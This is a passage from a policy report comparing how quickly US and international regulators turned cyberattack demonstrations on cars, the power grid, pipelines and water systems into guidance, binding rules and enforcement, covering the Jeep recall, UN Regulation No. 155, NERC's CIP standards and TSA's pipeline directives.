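NHTSA published general guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Modern Vehicles* (2016), 15 months after the recall. The agency recommended several layers of protection, so that a car would respond safely even if an attack succeeded. It advised manufacturers to separate critical systems from the rest, close network ports they don't need, keep logs and test their own products for weaknesses. NHTSA described the guidance as non-binding and acknowledged that no federal safety standard covered cybersecurity. But it argued that the Safety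 Act did, through manufacturers' general duty to keep their designs free of unreasonable risks.

A second edition followed in 2022 and is also non-binding (Oberti, Abrate and colleagues, 2024, *Navigating the road to automotive cybersecurity compliance*). This advice carries less weight than the FDA's because no NHTSA reviewer checks a car against it before sale. But if something goes wrong, a company that ignored the advice could find it harder to argue that its design was reasonable.

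Bills in Congress would have gone further. On 21 July 2015, the day NHTSA asked for the Jeep recall, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have ordered NHTSA and the Federal Trade Commission to write security and privacy rules for cars. It would also have created a rating system to tell buyers how secure each car was. It did not pass. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring cybersecurity plans for highly automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed it.

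A successor to the 2017 bill was before Congress in 2026. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would bar manufacturers from selling an automated driving system without a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to describe a plan for detecting and responding to attacks, including false commands to the vehicle. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to issue the corresponding standard. The bill covers only systems that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, so it would not apply to a car like the 2015 Jeep. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that a House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February, after Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, had withdrawn her support.

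In May the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which Consumer Reports (2026) expected to become part of a larger transport law. The table of contents of the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) lists wheelchair restraints, AM radio and daylight saving time, but no general cybersecurity standard for vehicles.

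Congress has shown more interest in where a car's technology comes from. On 3 December 2026, members of both parties announced a deal on a bill to ban connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 already restricted some Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. Such measures may keep out a hostile supplier, but they would not have prevented the flaw in the Jeep, which was a mistake, not sabotage.

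As of early December 2026, the United States has no binding safety standard that requires cars to resist attack, and NHTSA seems unlikely to write one soon. OMB, the White House budget office, describes the agency's planned rulemaking on automated driving as concerning tests of how the vehicles behave on the road. The agency is also short of staff, with 554 employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). Of 22 rules that Congress ordered between 2012 and 2015, NHTSA had finished six by 2022, all late. It will probably take longer over a rule that nobody has ordered it to write.

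### How UN Regulation No. 155 works

The UNECE's members adopted Regulation No. 155, on cybersecurity, in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. In each country that applies it, an approval authority checks both the manufacturer and its new models.

A manufacturer must first obtain a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning the procedures it uses to find, assess and treat the risk of attack. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires these procedures to cover development, production and the period afterwards until no car of that type remains in use. The manufacturer must also show how it manages risks from suppliers. The authority audits all this. In Britain, auditors interview the people involved and examine documents, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's web page *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A certificate lasts at most three years,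 and the authority must withdraw it if the company stops meeting the requirements.

Only then can the manufacturer get approval for a particular model. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment covering the car's connections to outside systems, then add proportionate protections and test them. The authority checks the paperwork and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer overlooked a listed threat, left a known risk untreated, did too little testing or supplied too little information.

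Annex 5 lists the threats, many of which match attacks that researchers had already demonstrated. They include malicious messages on the internal network, infected media, misuse of diagnostic connections and "superfluous internet ports left open", which roughly describes the Jeep's flaw. Other entries cover the manufacturer's servers, corrupted software updates and owners tricked into loading malware. The annex also lists protections against these threats. If one is irrelevant or too weak, the manufacturer has to find another. The manufacturer must also consider any other relevant risk, so the duty covers new methods, such as misleading a car's voice assistant, even if no entry describes them.

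After approval, the manufacturer must keep monitoring for attacks, including those on cars already registered, and report to the authority at least once a year. The report must confirm that the protections still work. If they don't, the authority can require a remedy, and it may withdraw the manufacturer's certificate if the response is inadequate. The manufacturer can then lose its approvals for the models concerned.

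Much of this leaves room for judgement, and one authority's idea of a "proportionate" protection may be stricter than another's. A manufacturer could therefore apply in whichever country checks least thoroughly. To discourage this, the regulation requires each authority to share its methods and minimum performance levels with the others before it first grants an approval, and the others can object. ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity, also provides some common ground. The regulation cites it as an example of what assessors need to know, and the VCA notes that its requirements correspond closely to the regulation's. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard, but Oberti and colleagues consider that doing so gives confidence that a design meets the regulation's principles.

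In the European Union the regulation has applied to new types of vehicle since 6 July 2022 and to existing types since 7 July 2024, with later dates for models made in small numbers. Manufacturers therefore had to bring older designs up to standard or stop selling them. In 2024 Porsche ended EU sales of the petrol Macan and of most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman, whose electronics predated the regulation. This is good evidence that the regulation affects what manufacturers sell, though Porsche made the decision itself and no authority refused an approval. Any refusals would be hard to count, because authorities notify one another of them but need not tell the public.

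### Whether exports protect American drivers

Some people argue that the United States doesn't need its own standard because its car makers export, and so have to meet the UN rules anyway. The argument has some merit. The management system covers how a company works, so engineers trained in threat analysis would probably also use it when they design cars for the American market. A fix to shared electronics also reaches every model that uses them. China has drawn up mandatory standards aligned with the UN regulation, which gives companies that sell there another reason to comply.

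But UN approval applies to types of vehicle, and a manufacturer doesn't have to submit a model that it sells only in North America, such as a large pickup truck. Porsche continued to sell its withdrawn models in the United States after it had stopped selling them in the EU, and American companies have the same incentive to keep selling older designs where the law allows it. Even if a US model had all the protections of its European version, nobody at NHTSA would have checked. Exports have probably improved the security of some American cars, but a buyer can't tell which ones, and a company can leave a protection out of its US models without breaking any US rule.

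### When there is no complete fix

The Jeep was an easy case for a recall because the carrier could close the port and new software could keep it closed. OnStar was harder to fix. GM changed the software in later models and tried to block calls from unauthorised numbers, but the researchers got around these measures, as Bitdefender reported. GM didn't manage to update the older cars until early 2015, partly because it had not designed them to receive updates over the mobile network.

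The Safety Act lets a manufacturer remedy a defect by repairing the car, replacing it or refunding its price. If NHTSA had demanded an OnStar recall in 2011, GM would not yet have been able to repair the software, and buying back millions of cars over an attack that no criminal had used would have been disproportionate. GM could have ended the risk of remote attack through the modem by disconnecting it, but the modem also called for help after a crash, so disconnecting it might have caused more deaths than it prevented.

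A recall can therefore deal with an unfixable weakness if the manufacturer can remove the vulnerable feature and drivers can do without it. Otherwise, NHTSA has to decide whether the risk left by a partial fix is reasonable, since the law forbids only unreasonable risks. The agency would have little to base that decision on, because a partial security fix may work for years or fail the week after someone publishes a way around it. NHTSA can revisit the decision later, as it did when it checked the Jeep repair.

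The UN regulation suits this kind of weakness better because it requires manufacturers to keep checking their protections and replace those that stop working, though an adequate replacement may not exist. Its strongest sanction, withdrawing approval, prevents further sales of a model but does not help people who already own one, for whom a recall is still more useful.

### The five dates

The attack here is the takeover of a car's driving controls through its digital systems. The 2010 experiment counts as the first demonstration, even though it needed a physical connection. Starting from the remote attacks of 2011 would shorten every interval by about a year. Thieves have used electronic tools to steal cars, but there is no documented case of an attacker taking over the controls of a moving car outside a test. Time from disruption has therefore not started in either system.

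The date of the first US guidance is debatable. NHTSA released its 2016 text as a proposal for comment, according to the agency's *U.S. DOT issues Federal guidance to the automotive industry* (2016). But it published no separate final version and later treated the text as a first edition, so the 2016 text counts as guidance here. If a proposal doesn't count, the first US guidance came in 2022, about 12 years after the demonstration. The UN guidance is a short cybersecurity guideline that the UNECE's vehicle forum produced in 2017.

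The Jeep recall counts as enforcement because NHTSA requested it and Fiat Chrysler, though it denied there was a defect, filed it under the Safety Act, which obliged the company to carry it out. The recall came before both the guidance and any binding rule. The intervals in brackets are measured from the demonstration.

| Event | United States | UN rules, as applied in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration | 19 May 2010 | 19 May 2010 |
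| First disruption | None documented | None documented |
| First guidance | 24 October 2016 (6.4 years) | 2017 (about 7 years) |
| First binding rule in force | Open case (more than 16.5 years) | 6 July 2022 (12.1 years) |
| First documented enforcement | 23 July 2015 (5.2 years) | Open case, unless an authority has refused an approval without publicity (more than 16.5 years) |

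## The North American electricity grid

The grid had a binding security rule about six months after the first public demonstration of an attack, compared with 15 years for US medical devices. The industry had been drafting security standards since 2003, and an accidental blackout had already led Congress to make such standards enforceable, so the demonstration was not the reason the rule came so quickly.

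### How industry and government write a standard

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that grew out of an industry association, writes standards for the United States and Canada. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a US government agency, decides whether those standards become binding in the United States. The standards cover the bulk power system, which is mostly large power stations and the lines that connect them, generally at 100 kilovolts or more, according to FERC. States regulate most of the lower-voltage lines that supply homes.

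In *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security*, Kelliher (2008), then chairman of FERC, described the procedure for setting grid standards to a House subcommittee. Someone requests a standard, and NERC posts the request for comment. A team of industry volunteers then writes a draft, which NERC posts as well. The industry votes on it, and approval requires two-thirds of the votes, weighted by sector. If opponents give specific reasons, the industry votes again. NERC's board then votes and sends the result to FERC, which holds its own round of public comment.

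FERC must then approve the standard or send it back, and cannot change the wording. It can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but the industry still drafts and votes on the text. This arrangement puts people who know the equipment in charge of the details, which matters when a badly designed safeguard could cause an outage. It also lets companies vote on their own obligations. When a standard is too weak, FERC has often approved it while ordering improvements, because rejecting it would leave companies with no new rule.

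NERC can finish an urgent standard within 60 days. Kelliher argued that this could still be too slow, since FERC might need to act within hours or days, and that a public procedure would reveal the weakness to attackers before companies had fixed it. Congress took more than seven years to respond. *Protecting the Electric Grid* (2011), a hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, dealt with one draft bill. In December 2015 Congress gave the Secretary of Energy the power to issue emergency orders, which the Secretary can use only after the president declares a grid security emergency. According to *CIP* (2026), a news page of the trade publication RTO Insider, NERC's board has since approved "sweeping changes" to the drafting process.

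### A blackout makes the standards enforceable

On 14 August 2003 a power line in Ohio touched a tree. A software bug had disabled the alarms in the local control room, so the operators didn't realise how serious the problem was, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. NERC's reliability standards were voluntary at the time, and investigators found that companies had violated several of them.

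Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made standards enforceable once FERC approved them. In 2006, FERC chose NERC to write them. Although the blackout was an accident, Congress included "cybersecurity protection" in its definition of a reliability standard, and malicious acts in its definition of a cybersecurity incident. FERC therefore never had to argue that an older duty, such as trimming trees, also covered hacking. NHTSA, by contrast, had to treat the Jeep's security flaw as an ordinary safety defect.

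A chronology by ERCOT (2008), the Texas grid operator, begins with a request for a security standard dated 2 May 2003, three months before the blackout. The industry approved eight Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards in March 2006, and NERC submitted them to FERC that August. FERC approved them in January 2008, four years and eight months after the request. Until June 2006, companies had only a voluntary security standard, which NERC had adopted in 2003.

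FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Order 706, 2008) took effect on 7 April 2008. The standards required companies to identify their critical equipment, control physical and electronic access to it, check the backgrounds of people with access, report incidents and plan for recovery. NERC gave companies until the end of 2010 to comply in full.

FERC also ordered NERC to remove several provisions that let companies avoid protections. The standards told companies to apply "reasonable business judgment", and sometimes let them skip a protection if they documented their "acceptance of risk". One company's failure on a shared grid can harm its neighbours, so these exceptions were less suitable there than they might be for a company whose failures hurt only itself. FERC allowed an exception for protections that were not technically feasible, but required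 NERC to specify the conditions for using it.

### The Aurora test

In March 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a generator in a test for the Department of Homeland Security, code-named Aurora. They sent commands that disconnected the generator from the grid and reconnected it when the two were out of step. The grid jerked the rotor back into step, and repeated shocks wrecked the machine. The equipment was built to obey each of these commands, so an engineer inspecting it for broken parts beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

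The public learned of the test from a video leaked to the press in late September 2007, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Cyber Attack!*. Three weeks later a House subcommittee held a hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *To Secure the Electric Grid* (2009). The subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, doubted that power companies had fully adopted the recommended protections. In July, before the leak, FERC had already proposed to approve the CIP standards, so the video cannot explain why they became binding.

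NERC had sent companies a voluntary advisory on Aurora. When it asked about their progress, they only had to answer "complete", "in progress" or "not performing". FERC wanted to require details of each company's plans, but trade associations worried about confidentiality, so FERC's staff interviewed willing companies instead. According to Kelliher, the staff had completed more than 20 interviews by May 2008, typically lasting six to eight hours. None of these companies had ignored the advisory, but they interpreted the threat and the remedies in widely different ways, and all of them asked for more technical information. Companies that volunteered were probably better prepared than the rest, so the industry as a whole may have been less prepared than these interviews suggest.

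### Companies decide what counts

The first CIP standards had a large loophole. Each company used its own method to decide which of its power stations, substations and control centres were critical, and most of the requirements applied only to computers essential to those sites. A company that classed none of its sites as critical was therefore exempt from most of the requirements.

*Critical Cyber Asset Identification* (Assante, 2009), a letter to the industry from NERC's chief security officer, reported how companies had used this freedom. Only 31 per cent of those that responded to a survey had identified at least one critical asset, and 23 per cent at least one critical computer system. Among companies that owned or operated power stations, 29 per cent had identified a critical asset. FERC (2009) cautioned that the survey gave a small company the same weight as one with many more generating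 units. Assante accepted that most small companies had nothing that deserved the highest priority, but concluded that other companies had probably left out equipment that qualified.

One reason was a planning principle that works well for accidents. Under "N minus 1", planners design the grid to survive the loss of any single large component. If the grid can cope without any one power station, no power station seems critical. FERC had rejected this reasoning in Order 706 because it led to the "nonsensical result" that no power station or substation needed protection from cyberattack. An attacker can disable several sites at once, or damage one so badly that others fail before it returns to service. Assante added that companies should consider misuse as well as loss, since an attacker who controls a substation can do more than switch it off. He advised them to assume everything was critical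 until they could show otherwise.

In Order 706, issued in January 2008, FERC required outside reviews of companies' lists. NERC later replaced the companies' own methods with fixed thresholds. Under version 5 of the standards, which FERC approved in November 2013 as Order 791, each system has a high, medium or low impact rating. For example, a control centre that manages more than 1,500 megawatts of generation in one interconnected grid rates at least medium. Companies had to comply for high- and medium-impact systems from July 2016, almost eight and a half years after Order 706.

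Fixed thresholds made lists easier to check, but companies can still miscount. In 2025, FERC's auditors reminded companies to include small, scattered generators in a control centre's total, according to slides published with *FERC and the Office of Electric Reliability Priorities and Current Focus Areas* (Ramlatchan, 2026).

### The attacks on Ukraine

On 23 December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, in the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by a cyberattack. They had entered the office networks of three regional distribution companies months earlier, through emails with infected attachments. They stole staff passwords, used them to reach the control systems remotely, and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations while operators watched. They also flooded a call centre with calls and damaged equipment that relayed commands. Crews restored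 power within about six hours by closing breakers by hand at the substations.

A second attack, on 17 December 2016, blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The attackers targeted a transmission substation and used malware that could send commands to grid equipment without a person operating each breaker. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

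No cyberattack is publicly known to have cut off electricity customers in North America, so the attacks on Ukraine's grid are useful for judging what the CIP standards would have covered. The 2016 attack hit the kind of high-voltage site the standards are meant to protect. The companies attacked in 2015 mostly ran local distribution, which the standards largely leave out. Langevin had complained about this omission in 2007.

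The 2015 attackers could use stolen passwords because the remote connections didn't require a second proof of identity. Version 5 requires one from anyone who connects remotely to a high-impact system, or to a medium-impact system with outside network connections. That rule would have made the attack harder at a covered site, though an intruder who already controlled an employee's computer might have found another route.

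### Three later gaps

Later standards deal with weaknesses that version 5 did not fix. In the table, the time for each standard runs from the date FERC first ordered NERC to act on the subject.

| Gap | FERC's first direction | FERC's approval | Compliance date | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | July 2016 | October 2018 | October 2020 | 4.2 years |
| Monitoring inside the network | January 2023 (Order 887) | June 2025 (Order 907) | October 2028 for control centres; October 2030 for other covered sites | 5.7 to 7.7 years |
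| Low-impact systems | November 2013 (Order 791) | March 2026 (CIP-003-11) | After December 2026 | Open case (more than 13 years) |

The supply chain standard requires companies to consider security when they buy equipment and software, because an attacker can tamper with a product before it arrives. FERC (2026) lists this among several subjects added since 2013, along with communications between control centres and the physical security of important transmission sites. Approval took a little over two years, and companies then had almost two more years to comply, including a three-month extension during the pandemic.

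The monitoring standard will require companies to watch for unusual activity in traffic inside the electronic perimeter around important systems. Earlier CIP standards concentrated on the perimeter itself, so an intruder who got past it, perhaps with a stolen password, could explore the network with little chance of detection. In Order 907 FERC approved the standard and told NERC to extend it to the systems that control access from outside the perimeter. NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026) presented the extended version for adoption that June.

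Control centres will have more than three years to comply after approval, longer than NERC and FERC took to write and approve the monitoring standard, so a faster ballot would remove less than half of the delay. Companies need time to choose equipment and install it without interrupting operations, but attackers can use that time too.

The delay in protecting low-impact systems, which make up most of the total, is harder to measure. FERC objected in 2013 that version 5 had no objective criteria for protecting them. Companies later had to adopt some basic controls, but NERC concluded in a 2022 review that these systems needed more, because an attacker could compromise many small sites together. Counting from that review, the wait for further controls is a little over four years so far.

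In Order 918, FERC (2026) approved three additions. Companies must verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords and similar information in transit, and detect malicious communications to or from low-impact systems with outside connections. The standard affects about 1,673 companies and other organisations. FERC estimated that it would cost each of the 406 small ones $33,938, including three years of paperwork.

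Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the standard required companies to detect intruders but set no deadline for acting on what they found. Haddad also wanted shared security centres and support for small utilities. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans, and that NERC would develop guidance on improving them. This only partly answers the objection, because a company can have a plan and still leave an alert unread over a weekend.

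### Virtual machines

Rules can also hold back a technology that would improve security. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical server can run several, and operators can move them to other hardware when something fails. Corporate data centres were using them widely before version 5 took effect, but the CIP standards were written for systems that each ran on identifiable equipment with a stable configuration inside a fixed perimeter. A company that used virtual machines risked an argument with auditors over what counted as a device and where its perimeter was.

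NERC began a project that included this problem in 2016, and FERC opened a public inquiry in 2020. In July 2024, NERC submitted revisions to 11 standards, along with four new definitions and 18 changed ones. The revisions don't require anyone to use virtual machines. FERC (2026) approved the package in March 2026, in Order 919. Most companies have until July 2028 to comply, 12 years after the project began, but they can adopt the new standards from late November 2026.

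The main dispute was about exceptions, as it had been in 2008. Some equipment, such as satellite clocks and door control panels, can't meet every requirement, and companies had needed NERC's approval for exceptions on technical grounds. NERC proposed letting companies decide for themselves whether a system could meet a requirement and, if it couldn't, document why and choose an alternative protection. Companies welcomed the change because repeated approvals delayed security upgrades. FERC accepted it but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, collect reports from companies that use the exception, and publish totals in an annual report to the commission. This seems a reasonable compromise, since companies no longer have to wait for permission and regulators can still see whether exceptions are becoming routine.

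Cloud computing could be the next reason to revise the standards. FERC's auditors warn that the current standards limit companies' ability to run high- and medium-impact systems in the cloud, according to the slides published with Ramlatchan.

### Penalties and incident reports

NERC and its regional bodies audit companies and can impose penalties, subject to FERC's review. The largest publicly known CIP penalty is a $10 million settlement that NERC filed in January 2019. It covered 127 violations, 13 of which NERC rated as serious. The company also had to correct the violations. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy. If those reports are right, the penalty was about 0.04 per cent of the company's annual revenue.

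Since September 2020, FERC and NERC have kept filings about CIP penalties confidential so that attackers can't use them to find weaknesses. The policy protects companies that haven't finished their repairs, but it prevents customers and researchers from judging how strict the regulators are. Some totals remain public. Five CIP standards accounted for more than 800 cases of noncompliance in 2025, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Says Violation Backlog Dropped in 2025* (2026). The most frequently violated operations and planning standard accounted for 89. FERC has run its own CIP audits since 2016 and had published 81 lessons from them by 2025, without naming the companies.

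Reports of attacks are much rarer. Since 2021 companies have had to report attempts to compromise important systems as well as successful attacks. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) counts two reports in 2021, eight in 2022, and three in each of the next two years. All 16 were reports of attempts, none of which affected the reliability of the bulk power system. In one 2024 case, attackers made so many failed login attempts that they locked about 20 users out of their accounts. For 2025 NERC received one qualifying report, the fewest on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

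The low count is poor evidence that attackers have lost interest. Companies have considerable freedom to decide what qualifies as an attempt, and NERC has been revising the standard to set a minimum expectation. Attacks that disrupted the grid would be harder to overlook, so their absence is more reassuring. But an intruder quietly preparing for a later attack would not appear in either count.

### Is compliance the same as security?

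Specialists at a 2026 workshop warned that complying with the CIP standards is not enough to keep a company secure, according to RTO Insider. Texas RE, the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, hosted the workshop, so the complaint does not come only from companies that dislike regulation.

Under NERC's first cybersecurity standards, a company could comply by deciding that it had no critical assets. Auditors rely heavily on documents, and a missing record can count as a violation even if the protection worked. The standards also lag behind known methods of attack. For example, the intruders in Ukraine spent months inside their victims' networks before the 2015 blackout, but North American companies need not monitor internal traffic until 2028 at the earliest. Texas RE's *CIP Roadmap*, a summary of NERC's January 2026 plan for future standards, suggests requiring more than a password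 for all interactive remote access, whatever a system's impact rating. Version 5 of the standards introduced that requirement for more important systems a decade earlier. NERC's planning also covers newer risks such as AI.

The standards still help. Voluntary advice produced uneven results after Aurora, and Assante's survey suggests that some companies will do as little as the rules allow. Even a slow and incomplete rule improves security at those companies. A second check on remote logins, for example, protects a control centre even if its owner cares only about passing an audit. The complaint is strongest as a warning to companies that have passed an audit and to regulators who treat a low violation count as proof of safety. Neither the count nor the absence of a North American blackout shows how much the standards have contributed.

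### The five dates

For the grid, the attack is deliberate manipulation of its control systems. The Aurora video counts as the first public demonstration because the test itself was secret. The 2015 Ukrainian blackout counts as the first disruption, just as WannaCry's effect on British hospitals did for US medical devices. If only North American blackouts counted, there would be no disruption to measure from yet.

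NERC's Aurora advisory, issued by the time of the hearing on 17 October 2007, counts as the first guidance, although NERC sent it to companies and did not publish it widely. The voluntary standard of 2003 does not count because FERC had not yet certified NERC as a standards body. The binding rule dates from April 2008, when Order 706 took effect. Audits did not begin until July 2009, and using that date instead would lengthen the interval between the first guidance and the binding rule from 0.5 to 1.8 years. NERC began filing penalties for CIP violations in 2010.

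| Event | Date | Time from demonstration | Time from disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public demonstration: Aurora video | Late September 2007 | – | – |
| First disruption: blackout in Ukraine | 23 December 2015 | 8.2 years | – |
| First guidance: NERC's Aurora advisory | By 17 October 2007 | At most 3 weeks | At least 8.2 years before the disruption |
| First binding rule in force: Order 706 | 7 April 2008 | 0.5 years | 7.7 years before the disruption |
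| First documented enforcement: NERC's CIP penalties | 2010 | About 3 years | 5 to 6 years before the disruption |

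## Pipelines and water systems in the United States

North American power companies had binding security standards more than seven years before the first blackout in Ukraine, but US pipelines and water systems still relied mainly on voluntary advice when attackers disrupted them. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, could issue emergency orders and did so within three weeks of a major shutdown. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, had no comparable power over its whole sector. It tried to use an old inspection requirement to cover hacking, but gave up after states and utilities sued.

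### Ten years of voluntary guidelines

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and made it responsible for the security of all transport, including pipelines. TSA published voluntary Pipeline Security Guidelines in 2011 and revised them in 2018. It asked each company to identify its critical facilities, such as a pumping station that supplies a whole city, and to protect those more heavily than the rest. It also recommended protections for control systems.

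In December 2018 the GAO reported that at least 34 of the 100 pipeline systems TSA ranked as highest-risk had identified no critical facilities. Power companies had done much the same when they drew up their own lists a decade earlier. The auditors partly blamed the guidelines, because companies could interpret the criteria for a critical facility in different ways. TSA also had few staff to check the companies' work, with 14 people in its pipeline branch in 2012 and 2013 and one in 2014.

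Chinese intruders had already broken into gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013, according to an alert that CISA and the FBI published in July 2021. The intrusions did not visibly interrupt anyone's gas supply, so they put little public pressure on TSA or the companies.

### The Colonial shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from Texas to the New York area, and supplies a little under half the fuel used on the East Coast. On 7 May 2021 the company found ransomware, which is malware that locks files until the victim pays, on its office network. The attackers had used a stolen password to log in to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity.

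The ransomware is not known to have reached the computers that run the pipeline. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, partly because it feared the infection would spread. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, some of which the FBI later recovered. The company began restarting the pipeline on 12 May, but by then drivers in several south-eastern states were queuing for petrol and many filling stations had run out.

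An attacker can therefore stop a physical service without touching its controls if the operator can't be sure they are safe. A security rule that covered only the control system would not have applied to the account these attackers used to get in.

### The first two orders

TSA issued its first pipeline directive on 27 May 2021, effective the next day. *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), a notice from TSA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, explains the legal basis. The head of TSA may issue a directive without notice or public comment after determining that transport security requires it immediately. Such a directive lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. The board ratified this one on 3 July.

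The order applied to companies that TSA had designated as operators of critical pipelines, and it gave them three duties:

1. **Report incidents.** Companies had to tell CISA about a cybersecurity incident within 12 hours.
2. **Name a coordinator.** Someone had to be available to TSA and CISA at all hours.
3. **Find the gaps.** Companies had to compare their practices with TSA's guidelines, identify shortcomings, and draw up a plan and timetable for fixing them.

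The third duty made the voluntary guidelines the benchmark for a mandatory assessment, but the order did not yet require any specific protections.

TSA issued a second directive on 19 July, which added protections and took effect a week later. According to a second DHS notice, also titled *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021), operators had to implement specified measures against attack, drawn from NIST guidelines and recent CISA alerts. They also had to write a plan for keeping their office and control systems working after an intrusion, and have an outside party review the design of their network security every year. The board unanimously supported the directive and ratified it in August.

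Operators disliked the second directive much more than the first. They complained that it prescribed detailed measures and short deadlines, and that TSA had given them little time to comment on drafts. Some of the measures were routine in an office but awkward on a pipeline. For example, an office worker can restart a laptop to install a security patch, but a pipeline controller may run for months without a pause, and restarting it at the wrong moment could interrupt the flow of fuel. TSA could approve alternatives, but each request took time. In October 2021 three Republican senators asked the department's inspector general to examine how TSA had used its emergency powers on pipelines and planned to use them on railways.

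The operators had a good case on the details, which a public comment period might have corrected. Their case against acting at all was weaker, because the guidelines had been voluntary for ten years and a third of the highest-risk systems had not completed an early step.

### From measures to outcomes

TSA rewrote the second directive in July 2022. The new version specified results that operators must achieve and let them choose how. There were four:

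- The pipeline's control systems must be able to keep running safely if the office network is compromised, and the reverse.
- Only authorised people and devices may have access to important systems.
- The company must monitor those systems and detect attacks on them.
- It must apply security patches in good time, starting with those that matter most.

The first outcome addresses what went wrong at Colonial. An operator that has separated its two networks and tested the separation has less reason to shut down a pipeline because of ransomware in the billing department.

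Operators had to commit to specific measures for achieving the required outcomes. DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025) lists three documents that the directives require. An implementation plan, which TSA must approve, describes the company's chosen measures and its schedule. A response plan covers what the company will do during an incident. An assessment plan, which the company sends to TSA every year, describes its programme for testing whether the measures work.

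Under the 2021 text, a company that couldn't patch a controller on schedule had to ask for an exception. The 2022 text let it propose isolating the controller until the next planned maintenance, and TSA would judge the proposal as part of the whole plan. Like UN Regulation No. 155 for cars, this arrangement depends on the reviewers' judgement. A regulator can check a password deadline with a short list of questions, but needs engineers to judge whether two networks are really separate.

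In May 2022, TSA also extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24, matching the deadline it had set for other surface transport and for aviation.

### Renewing an emergency

Each directive ran for about a year at most, so TSA kept replacing them. By July 2024 it had issued ten, five in each series, and the board had ratified each one in less than six weeks. The 2024 editions were due to expire in May and July 2025. The board let TSA extend them without a new vote if it changed only the expiry date, recorded why conditions warranted the extension and told the board.

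DHS justified the renewals by pointing to the continuing threat and to intelligence assessments that China could probably disrupt US pipelines. The threat may well have justified the requirements, but it is a weaker reason for skipping public comment, because three years is long enough for a comment period. Annual expiry also makes planning harder for a company that needs several years to rebuild a network.

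TSA proposed a permanent rule in November 2024, about three and a half years after the first directive. The rule would turn the main pipeline requirements into a regulation and apply a similar programme to larger freight and passenger railways. It would affect roughly 300 transport companies in all. The comment period closed in February 2025, and TSA does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December 2026.

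### A duty to assess water systems

Water utilities have been legally required to consider attackers for longer than any other industry described so far. In 2002 Congress required every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its vulnerability to terrorism and other intentional acts, including the vulnerability of its "electronic, computer or other automated systems". A 2018 law replaced this with a broader assessment of risk and resilience. Utilities must review that assessment and their emergency plan every five years.

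Neither law set a minimum level of protection. Under the 2018 law, a utility certifies to the EPA that it has done the assessment but does not send it in, so the agency sees the assessment only if it inspects the utility. In May 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 per cent of the utilities it had inspected since the previous September had violated the law's basic requirements, and that some still used default passwords. The law does not require smaller systems to do an assessment.

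### Reading cybersecurity into inspections

On 3 March 2023 the EPA tried to close the gap with a memorandum to the states. Most states run the federal drinking water programme within their borders, and their inspectors carry out "sanitary surveys", typically every three years for a community system. They look at the water source, treatment, pumps, storage and how staff operate them. If they find a significant deficiency, such as a cracked tank, the state must make the utility correct it.

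The EPA argued that its regulations already required states to review a system's equipment and operation, and that at a modern utility this equipment includes the computers that control pumps and chemical doses. It concluded that states had to check the security of those computers during a survey and treat a serious weakness as a significant deficiency. A state could use its own inspectors, accept an assessment by the utility or an outside specialist, or rely on another state programme that was at least as strict.

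The EPA regarded this as an explanation of existing rules, so it did not publish a proposal or invite comments first. The FDA had reasoned similarly when it interpreted its quality rules for medical devices as covering cybersecurity, but nobody sued the FDA over it.

Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued the EPA in April 2023, and two national associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the agency lacked the authority to issue the memorandum, since Congress had dealt with water cybersecurity separately in 2018 and exempted small systems. They also argued that the memorandum created new duties, which the EPA could impose only through a regulation with public comment. They objected that inspectors trained to check pumps and chlorine were not qualified to audit computer networks, and that published survey results could show attackers where to look. They also said that small, underfunded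 utilities would struggle to comply, according to the New York Times article *Hacks on U.S. Water Supply Follow Years of Warnings and Neglect* (Volz, 2026).

In July 2023 the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit suspended the memorandum while the case continued, in a short order that gave no reasons. The EPA withdrew the memorandum in October, citing the litigation, so no court ruled on whether its reading was right.

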